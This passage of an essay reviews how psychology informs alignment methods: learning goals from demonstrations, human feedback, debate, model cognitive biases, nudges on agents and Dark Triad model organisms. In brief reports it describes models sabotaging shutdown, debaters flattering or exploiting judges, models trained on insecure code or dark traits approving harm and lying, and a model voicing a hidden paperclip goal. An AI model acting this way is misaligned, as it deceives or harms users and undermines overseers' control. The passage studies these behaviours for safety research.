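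The order of training can matter for reasons unrelated to child development. *Physics of Language Models* found that examples of corrected mistakes belong in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, and developers have to choose some order for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To find out whether teaching morality in stages helps, they could train copies of one model on the same examples of good conduct in easy-first, hard-first and random orders, with the pool of examples growing at the same rate in each. They would then need to test the copies on unfamiliar dilemmas, and test them again after further reinforcement learning that rewards something else. If the easy-first copy still did better after that, developers would have a reason to take developmental order seriously in alignment.

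## When the psychology describes the people doing the training

The networks trained on a newborn's view of the world would be just as robust if infants turned out to see differently. Mistakes about people matter more for a robot that learns its task by watching its owner. Its designers build in an assumption about how people act so that it can interpret what she does, and if that assumption is false, the robot may learn the wrong goal. The owner is part of the training system, as the raters are in RLHF, so the method depends on the psychology being right.

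### Inferring a goal from an action

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from a person's behaviour to the reward that would explain it. People make mistakes, so a single slip would mislead a method that expected perfect choices. Designers therefore often use a version of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959:

probability of an action ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

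The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk and has to work out whether the grass is off limits. Suppose she can take the pavement or cross the grass. If the grass is open to walkers, both routes are worth 10 points to her. If it is off limits, the pavement is still worth 10 but the grass only 8. With β at 1, someone who knows that the grass is off limits takes the pavement with a probability of

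e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + e⁸) ≈ 0.88

Someone who knows that the grass is open takes the pavement with probability 0.5. The robot starts with even odds that the grass is off limits, then sees her take the pavement. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.5), or about 64%. If she had crossed the grass, it would have fallen to about 19%.

The answer depends heavily on β. If the designers had set β to 3, one walk across the grass would have lowered the probability to about 0.5%. A careless person who sometimes cuts across forbidden lawns would then leave the robot almost certain of something false.

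### Showing and doing

The formula describes someone who only wants to get to the other side. A person who knows the robot is learning might cross the grass on purpose, to show that it is open.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people behave this way. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others knew that a partner would watch their route and have to use it to find the goal. For two of the goals, one final approach revealed the destination better than the other. People who expected to be watched took it in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

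The second experiment used tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. People doing the task walked efficiently to the end. Those showing it visited more of the safe colours and sometimes went back and forth over them, returning to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of routes to a standard algorithm that assumes the person is only doing the task. It still learned the rewards better from the people showing the task.

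Their model of a teacher adds a step to the formula. The teacher picks a demonstration in proportion to how strongly it would lead a learner to the truth. In the park, a robot that assumes she isn't teaching would put the chance that the grass is open at 81% after she crosses it and 36% after she takes the pavement. A teacher choosing in those proportions crosses open grass 69% of the time, instead of 50%. A robot that allows for this learns more when she takes the pavement, because a teacher would probably have crossed the grass if she could. It then puts the chance that the grass is off limits at 71% instead of 64%.

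*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) built the same reasoning into a method for learning human goals, relying on research by Patrick Shafto and colleagues on how people teach with examples. In this method, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, and she teaches the robot about it only to the extent that doing so will help her reach it.

Their test was a simulated kitchen. In one scenario the person wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that interprets her actions literally still fails to work out the recipe. One that expects her to be informative concludes that she wants soup, since someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right meal this often:

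| Simulated person | Standard method | With teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but both the demonstrations and the robot's interpretation of them changed between the columns, because in the standard method the person ignores what the robot is learning. More importantly, no people took part. The simulated cook followed the same formula that the robot used to interpret her, so the results show what the method could achieve if the psychology were exactly right.

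### Mistaking a doer for a teacher

Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the psychology is wrong. A designer can make two mistakes. A literal robot, which assumes that people are just doing the task, may meet a teacher. A pedagogic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, may meet someone who isn't. Milli and Dragan proved that the second mistake is never the better one, whatever the task:

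teacher and pedagogic robot ≥ teacher and literal robot ≥ doer and literal robot ≥ doer and pedagogic robot

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot's strategy is the best reply to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a doer does. The third holds because the literal robot's strategy is the best reply to a doer. In the park, a doer takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is open, and the pedagogic robot infers too much from that choice.

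The proof assumes that teachers help a literal robot, but real people might not. Milli and Dragan therefore reused the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited sixty people. Each robot had to guess which of eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot watching doers did significantly worse than a literal robot watching teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, whereas the pedagogic robot had done better in simulations with ideal teachers. The difference with real people was not statistically significant.

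One reason is that people who mean to teach don't always do so. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, while the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those showing it. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot's accuracy was also 90% when each simulated person mixed the two styles to a different degree. It was 97% when everyone mixed them to the same degree, so much of the drop came from differences between people.

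This doesn't explain the whole result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider this the best reason to prefer the literal robot, which is more robust to departures its designers didn't foresee.

Milli and Dragan tried to remedy this by giving the robot a more accurate model of people, one that mixed the two styles. It predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve. They also proved that a better model of behaviour can make the guesses worse. In their example, people with goal A take action 1 twice and action 2 once, while people with goal B take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. The other reverses the frequencies for goal B, making action 2 twice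 as common as action 3, so the observed actions are only a quarter as probable under it.

Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal under both models, so only action 2 is ambiguous. The accurate model gives even odds for the goal behind it, and the inaccurate one gives goal B a probability of two thirds. Goal B was behind two of the three cases. The probability of getting all three right is therefore 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 15%, with the inaccurate model, and 1/8, or 12.5%, with the accurate one. Both models start with equal probabilities for the two goals, although B is twice as common as A, and the inaccurate model does better because its other error cancels this one.

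A designer therefore can't choose a model of people just because psychologists have confirmed it. Ho and colleagues' finding is sound, and their teaching model describes most teachers better than the literal model does, but it gave the robot no advantage with real people. The safer use of the finding may be to encourage people to teach while the robot keeps using the literal model, since even a standard algorithm learned more from demonstrations meant to teach.

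### What praise and criticism refer to

People also teach with praise and criticism, and a learner needs some rule for interpreting them. The simplest rule is to treat praise as a reward and collect it as often as possible. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that this often produces cycles in which the learner repeats whatever earns praise and does something its trainer never intended. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained a virtual animal in two experiments, and their feedback was better explained as comments on its actions than as rewards for it to maximize. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) contrasts the same two hypotheses and favors communication.

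TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, and COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, both treat feedback as a comment. They differ about the standard behind it. TAMER assumes that people judge an action by how well it serves the task, whatever the learner usually does. COACH assumes that they judge it against the learner's current behaviour:

feedback = value of this action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

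Suppose three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10 points. A learner that has always taken the worst route should receive +4 for trying the middle one, while a learner that has mastered the best route should receive −4 for the same choice. Under TAMER's assumption, the trainer gives both learners the same feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They learned in advance that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round every dog took the same route, a safe detour. Participants responded to each step with a slider that ran from −50, for punishments such as scolding and a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats. For the first step of that round, the bad dogs received 9.8 on average, the alright dogs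 −18.3 and the good dogs −10.8.

The same step earned praise or criticism depending on what the dog had done before, so TAMER's assumption is false, at least for this task. COACH's formula doesn't fit perfectly either. Under that formula, the alright dogs should have earned about zero because they repeated their usual route, and the good dogs should have earned the harshest response because they got worse. Instead the alright dogs had the lowest average, though the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. Perhaps people were also punishing a lack of progress.

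A false assumption about praise can directly harm training. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot, giving it a rapid series of rewards for staying still when it saw a ball. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. The robot then drove off, because TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying still was. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for an action strengthens it.

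With COACH, the robot also learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while with TAMER it learned only the three that didn't require the trainer to combine simpler skills. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used strategies that COACH was designed to exploit, so an ordinary owner might get different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to Minecraft, where the agent learns from raw pixels, and kept the same premise about what feedback means.

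RLHF raters who compare two answers side by side avoid part of this problem. If they become harder to please as the model improves, they hold both answers to the same stricter standard, so their preference between the two stays the same.

### Debates with a human judge

Praise and comparison require people who can recognize good behaviour. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for questions that people can't answer alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which has won, and training rewards the winner. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. If one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to follow these arguments but doesn't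 have to come up with them.

Irving and Amanda Askell argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the success of this method depends partly on people. The debaters learn to say whatever convinces the judge. They do this by exposing errors, including the judge's own, if the judge is good, but flattering his opinions may work best if he accepts anything that confirms them. Irving and Askell suspect there is a threshold of ability above which debate improves judgments and below which it worsens them, and they don't know which side most people fall on.

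Because AI systems could not yet argue well in ordinary language, researchers proposed experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge. In one prototype, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only one pixel for each side. The honest debater usually won in informal play, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions of the photograph. But a judge could expose the liar by giving each side 15 seconds to list details, which is hard for a person who is inventing them but might be easy for a machine. In an informal debate about computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and so sided with the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

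Language models can now play the debaters, and three experiments have compared debate with a single AI adviser who argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar technologies, choosing judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. These are the judges' accuracies without help and then with it:

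| Experiment | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate did better each time, but the size of the benefit depends on the conditions. Khan and colleagues' judges did best, with unusual help from software that marked which quotations really came from the story. A debater with a true answer could often prove it with a quotation, which isn't possible when the dispute is about reasoning. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate beat the single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics the gap was under 5 points and not statistically significant, although debate is supposed to help most when the judge starts out wrong.

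Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden text, which is closer to how people would use the method. The improvement was significant, but the debate group started below 50% on questions with two possible answers. Random guessing would have brought the judges to about 50%, so perhaps half of the gain is weak evidence about the quality of the arguments.

Using several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Irving and Askell had expected voting to raise accuracy if judges are usually right and lower it if they are usually wrong. For example, the majority of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Letting the judges talk to one another after the debate brought no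 further improvement.

All three comparisons use an adviser that is wrong half the time, so judges who simply trust it do badly. Real systems are usually right, which tempts people to defer to them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 participants that a model was usually but not always correct. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

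Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people helped by a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model for the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer every question they can.

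In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding also swayed human judges towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was right.

Developers might avoid these weaknesses by replacing the human judge with a model, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does. Experiments on people then provide little evidence about whether the method will work. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%.

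### Why experiments on people count for more here

Because TAMER interpreted praise incorrectly, a robot drove away from the ball. When a method depends on people in this way, an experiment on people tests part of the method, not just an analogy used to justify it. Researchers need to know only whether the finding holds for the people who will do the training and how the algorithm uses that finding.

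Either condition can fail. The first may not hold for Ho and colleagues' finding, because their volunteers were showing a route to another person, and people may teach machines differently. Milli and Dragan's pedagogic robot failed the second because it used a true finding in a way that made the robot fragile.

Training also gives debaters a reason to look for mistakes that judges rarely make in an ordinary experiment. Irving and Askell therefore ask whether the *winning* strategy is honest, which is a harder test than whether honest debaters usually win. Khan and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result with AI judges: selecting the most persuasive of several arguments made verdicts more accurate in debates, but less accurate with a single adviser. However, Carro and colleagues cite a study in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit it. A study of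 human judges can go out of date in the same way, so researchers will have to repeat it as the debaters improve, even if the judges stay the same.

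## Do people and language models fail on the same tasks?

The people who shape a language model include raters, debate judges, and the many others who wrote the text it learns to predict in pretraining. That text gives comparisons between people and language models some support that a comparison between Hex players and a Hex program lacks. If human habits of thought leave traces in writing, a model that predicts the writing well may show the same habits, even though it works very differently from a brain.

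### What training on human text allows

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. Their example is a story in which Linda asks David, an ex-colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model continues the story better if it keeps track of what each character wants. They argue that a model therefore learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human psychology can then help predict what the Assistant will do, much as it helps predict what a character in a well-written novel will do.

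Marks and colleagues' best evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. They explain that someone who adds security flaws to code unasked is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same code did not have this effect when the prompts in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

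The argument supports predictions about behaviour that human writing records, especially about which traits and actions go together. It doesn't support predictions about how a model learns, because the text mostly contains what people wrote after they had learned. A limit of the human body or brain, such as a short memory span, carries over only if it affected the text. The argument also gives no evidence that the model feels what the character would feel. Some of the characters aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said its goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of AIs in stories about AI takeover.

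Models also make mistakes that few people would, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the model's limited ability, just as a fictional character may get a fact wrong because the author didn't know it. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which errors count as failures of ability.

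If human-like biases come from human text, a model's biases should depend more on its pretraining than on its fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this part of the argument. The study fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times per combination. It then measured 32 cognitive biases and compared the models' bias profiles. Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.10 (1 would mean tight, well-separated groups), compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data and 0.01 for random groups. Pretraining mattered more, though the groups were loose. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

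But training on human text did not reliably produce human biases. People tend to overvalue outcomes that are certain. On a scale where positive scores indicate this bias and negative scores its opposite, the original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.17 and that of OLMo scored −0.13. Since the two models also differ in network design, the experiment can't show which feature of pretraining caused the difference.

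### Six tasks on which thinking makes people worse

A comparison with people is more convincing when it predicts something surprising. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for tasks on which thinking in words makes *people* worse, and tested whether chain-of-thought reasoning also harms models. They chose six kinds of task and adapted one well-known psychology experiment for each:

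- **Artificial grammar.** People see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow them. They often do well without being able to explain why. In some studies, though not all, trying to find the rules makes them worse.
- **Faces.** People who describe a face in words recognise it less well afterwards. The models had to pick out the same person from five faces that all fitted one description.
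- **Rules with exceptions.** People learn which of two labels each vehicle has. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time, while another, such as the licence plate, identifies each vehicle individually. People who try to explain the labels look for a general rule and learn more slowly.
- **Contradictions.** People who first explain how two inconsistent statements could both be true become worse at noticing the inconsistency.
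- **Tilting cups.** People must judge how much water to put in a cup so that, when it tilts together with another cup, the water reaches both rims at once. Imagining the movement works better than reasoning about it in words.
- **Choosing a flat.** People see 48 statements about four flats, for four seconds each. They choose better after a distracting task than after deliberation.

Liu and colleagues expected harm mainly in the first three tasks. They attribute people's difficulty with these tasks to the limits of language, which captures simple rules well but fine visual detail, complex grammars and arbitrary exceptions poorly. A language model should share those limits. In the other three tasks, a lack of training in logic or a small working memory holds people back, or experience of moving objects helps them, and models differ from people in each of these respects.

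Three models attempted all six tasks. The first number in each cell is the result when the model answered directly, and the second is the result with reasoning:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar (% correct) | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces (% correct) | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Exceptions (passes needed to learn) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |
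| Contradictions, one of three datasets (% correct) | 53.2 → 93.9 | 62.7 → 58.8 | 65.2 → 67.5 |
| Tilting cups (% correct) | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Flats, closest choices (% correct) | 47 → 45 | 35 → 50 | 50 → 62 |

Reasoning significantly lowered accuracy on artificial grammars in seven of the eight models tested with and without it. The paper's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 percentage points, compares GPT-4o with o1-preview, a different model whose reasoning the researchers couldn't turn off. GPT-4o's own drop of 23.1 points when it used reasoning is a fairer estimate. All six models tested on face recognition did worse with reasoning, five of them significantly.

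The vehicle task also suggests why reasoning hurt performance. GPT-4o with reasoning stopped improving at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is the share that the general rule gets right. When the prompt firmly told it to match licence plates, it learned as fast as it did without reasoning. The model had been making the same mistake as people, relying on the general rule even though it was able to match the plates.

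Results on the other tasks were mixed. Reasoning greatly helped GPT-4o notice contradictions, but made Gemini 1.5 Pro somewhat worse on two of the three datasets. Reasoning made no significant difference on the cups task, perhaps because the models were poor at it either way. It mostly helped on the flats task, since the models could reread every statement and add up the advantages. It didn't help Llama 3.1 70B, which often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

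### Was it a fair test?

The rule that whatever impairs people also impairs models held on three of six tasks. A refined rule, that an impairment carries over to models when its cause does, fits all six reasonably well. Linking the impairment to its cause gives the analogy the kind of connection between features that Bartha asks for, and makes it much more useful than a general claim that models think like people.

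The refined rule deserves most credit if it came before the results. Liu and colleagues present it before their experiments, but they also use it to explain the tasks where the simple rule failed. A dated public record of the predictions would show which came first. They also acknowledge that changing the tasks may have removed some effects. For example, reasoning might also harm a model's choice of flat if the model had to rely on a limited memory of the statements.

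To check whether psychology had helped them find harmful cases more efficiently than chance, they then compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without reasoning. None of 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set had as large an average loss. However, the 50 results come from only six tasks and several are variations of one another, so they carry less information than 50 independent tests would. The comparison supports using psychology to look for failures, but less strongly than the figure of 100,000 suggests.

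### Newer models and other tasks

Much newer models are now in use, but later studies have mostly tested related ideas instead of repeating the six tasks. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the artificial grammar result. Implicit bias tests may depend on the same kind of learning, in which people or models learn which things tend to occur together. Reasoning that disrupts this learning lowers accuracy on grammars, but it could help when the learned association is a stereotype. The study found that reasoning selectively reduced implicit bias.

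In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on theory of mind. The hardest of the three tests asks about beliefs nested several levels deep, such as what one character thinks another believes. On this test, o3's accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. Effort made almost no difference on the other two tests. Some reasoning could still help on the hardest test, where prompting DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its score from 67% to 72%.

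This looks like human overthinking, but part of the cause seems to be different. Reasoning models improved markedly when Gong and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options. With the options, they had tended to look for the most plausible match instead of working out the answer. People may do the same in exams, but that habit is unrelated to the limits of language that explain the grammar and face results.

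*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means but hurt with some trick questions and questions about everyday physics. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models did better on four of six tests. It concludes that reasoning helps on tasks that reward computation and can hurt on tasks that reward pattern recognition, and its example of the latter is LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning. Thinking aloud doesn't usually impair people's logical problem solving, so this result goes against the human pattern. Both studies support the narrower claim that reasoning can do harm, but their explanations for the harm came after the results. Liu and colleagues have published their six datasets, so anyone could record predictions and then test current models on them.

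### Errors that came and went

Models can also stop resembling people from one generation to the next. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models cognitive reflection tests, puzzles like the bat and ball in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. They also used questions containing an error that readers tend to overlook. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they tested ten generations of models.

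As the models grew larger and more fluent, they made *more* of the intuitive mistakes that people make. But the ChatGPT models that followed mostly answered correctly. They often wrote out their working, so Hagendorff and colleagues told them to give the shortest possible answer without explanation. Accuracy fell, but the models still solved a large majority of the puzzles. The researchers conclude that the ChatGPT models had developed good intuition.

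The models may instead have learned to recognise the type of puzzle. The internet has many explanations of the bat-and-ball problem, and a model trained on them can learn the trap along with the solution. Marks and colleagues mention that models give bizarre answers to altered versions of famous riddles, as we would expect if they rely partly on familiar forms. Researchers could separate the two explanations with puzzles that have an equally tempting wrong answer but an unfamiliar structure.

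Someone who had tested the models just before ChatGPT and predicted that the next generation would share people's intuitive errors would have been wrong. But there is no single trend towards or away from human behaviour, because a model can apparently stop making a human mistake in arithmetic while its preferences become more like people's. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments originally designed to reveal human biases on several families of models. On questions about preferences, the answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced.

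### Shopping agents and nudges

A nudge is a small change in how options appear that influences a choice without removing any option. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) tests nudges on AI agents that operate websites by clicking and typing as a person would. They adapted an experiment that other researchers had run on people. Each agent visited an online grocery and chose one of two products in each of six categories. In one condition, the shop had preselected one of the products. In another, the shop labeled one as having the highest customer satisfaction.

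The researchers classified the preselected option as a nudge that works on automatic thinking, and the label as one that works on reflection. From dual-process theory they predicted that reasoning would weaken the first and strengthen the second. They ran 3,600 agents based on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, half with reasoning turned off and half with it set to high. These are the estimated shares of choices that went to the promoted product:

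| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held. Reasoning cut the odds of keeping the preselected product by about half and raised the odds of following the label by about 70%. The effects varied widely between models. Reasoning lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, the level expected by chance, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate of following the label from 91% to 99%. Some Claude models were already at 100% in certain conditions, so their rates could not rise.

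However, the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than the people in the original experiment did. Among people, a liking for effortful thought made only a weak and inconsistent difference to how well the nudges worked, so the theory about people described the agents better. Halimeh and colleagues warn that turning on a model's reasoning isn't the same as comparing people with different habits of thought, and they limit the analogy to observable behaviour.

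A simpler account could also explain the two results. A satisfaction rating gives a shopper information about a product, while preselection gives little. An agent that spends longer looking for relevant information should therefore give more weight to the rating and less to the preselection, whether or not it has anything like two systems of thought. The experiment used only one nudge of each type, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would include an uninformative nudge that works through reflection and an informative one that works automatically.

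### Dark traits in people and models

Psychologists call the personality traits Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy the Dark Triad. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared people who have these traits with models trained to express them. They gave 318 people questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games that rewarded lying or risk-taking. They then fine-tuned seven language models to answer personality questionnaires in the most extreme way, using as few as 36 statements for a trait. Half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

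The effects went beyond the training questions. Models trained on all three traits approved of 44% of harmful actions in dilemmas where no common moral theory would justify the harm, up from 22% before training. They told an average of 1.44 selfish lies in three opportunities, up from 1.03. Copies trained to give the opposite answers scored lower on dark traits than the original models, which shows that fine-tuning alone didn't cause the effects.

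Lulla and colleagues say that these changes closely mirror human antisocial behaviour. The match is much weaker for the individual traits. These are the models' average scores, from 1 to 5, on a separate questionnaire:

| Trained to express | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
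| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Every group scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had trained. The models trained on Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than the models trained on psychopathy. This may be partly because OpenAI's rules excluded 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements from its models' training. But the pattern looks more like general nastiness than three distinct personalities.

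People and models also responded differently to the dilemmas. Among people, Machiavellianism correlated with accepting harm that serves a greater good, but hardly at all with accepting harm that no moral theory would justify. In models, Machiavellian training raised approval of the first kind of harm by 22 points and of the second by 32.

Lulla and colleagues report that narcissistic people and narcissistic models both tend to tell selfish lies, but the evidence about people is unreliable. When they used their measures to predict narcissism in people whose data they had set aside, the predictions were on average slightly worse than guessing the mean for everyone (a cross-validated R² of −0.09). The corresponding R² for psychopathy was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

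Similar scores would not show similar causes. Lulla and colleagues think that a lack of feeling for others underlies dark traits in people, and the models' answers to an empathy questionnaire changed in the same direction. But a model could give those answers because novels, case studies and internet arguments describe callous people as also being dishonest. Marks and colleagues' account predicts this result without any emotional deficit. Lulla and colleagues did not examine the models' internal workings, which they list as a limitation. Even when the same thing makes a task harder for people and models, the reason may not be known. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) found that words with similar meanings made a new analogy task harder for both, but they consider it unclear whether step-by-step thinking helps both for similar reasons.

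### What evidence a human description needs

In June 2026 Gupta, Nutter and colleagues published *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in terms of human traits or motives, such as deception and self-preservation. They don't object to the human terms, but they think that many studies claim more than their evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of claim, each needing its own evidence:

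| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model behaves in a certain way | A clear definition and a measured rate under stated conditions |
| The behaviour has harmful effects | The same effect across varied prompts, users and settings, tested on people where people are affected |
| A particular cause produces the behaviour | Experiments that change the suspected cause, and tests of other explanations |

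One group of researchers reported that models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which suggested self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

In their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-off points, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and beauty, and nearly 6% of its coherent answers to other questions were misaligned. Unusual training data can therefore make a model's behaviour somewhat worse even when the data is harmless. They also tested probes intended to detect deception, which often raised false alarms when a model was being sarcastic or translating someone else's lie.

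By these standards, Lulla and colleagues have good evidence that their training data caused the change in behaviour, because training on opposite answers had the opposite effect, but they lack evidence that a shared empathic deficit caused it. They could test this by finding an internal feature that corresponds to concern for others, changing it directly, and checking whether dishonesty and approval of harm change with it while general ability stays the same. Fine-tuning models on odd but harmless personality answers would also show how much of the effect comes from unusual data alone.

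Defenders of describing models in human terms can reply that such descriptions may predict behaviour without any claim about inner states. An engineer who says a chess program "wants" to protect its queen may predict its next move correctly without settling whether it wants anything. Marks and colleagues make a similar case for describing the Assistant as a character. Gupta and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that intuitive terms help researchers notice what to look for, and that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model. But they ask that each study define its terms and not present a pattern of behaviour as proof of intent.

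The reply is strongest where the human description predicts something that a plainer one doesn't, as with models trained on insecure code. If unusual training data simply damaged the model, adding a request for insecure code to the training prompts should make little difference. But if the model is learning what sort of character the Assistant is, the request should matter a great deal, because a person who writes insecure code when asked isn't showing malice. The second prediction is correct, though Marks and colleagues offer it largely as an explanation of results that others had already found.

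A description that predicts behaviour in familiar conditions may fail in new ones, where the mechanism matters more. Psychologists' findings about how people choose flats didn't carry over to models that could reread every statement. Marks and colleagues don't know whether everything an AI assistant does comes from the character it portrays, or whether the underlying network could have aims of its own. If the network does have its own aims, a correct psychological profile of the Assistant would not reveal them.

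## Human values as a guide to what reward training produces

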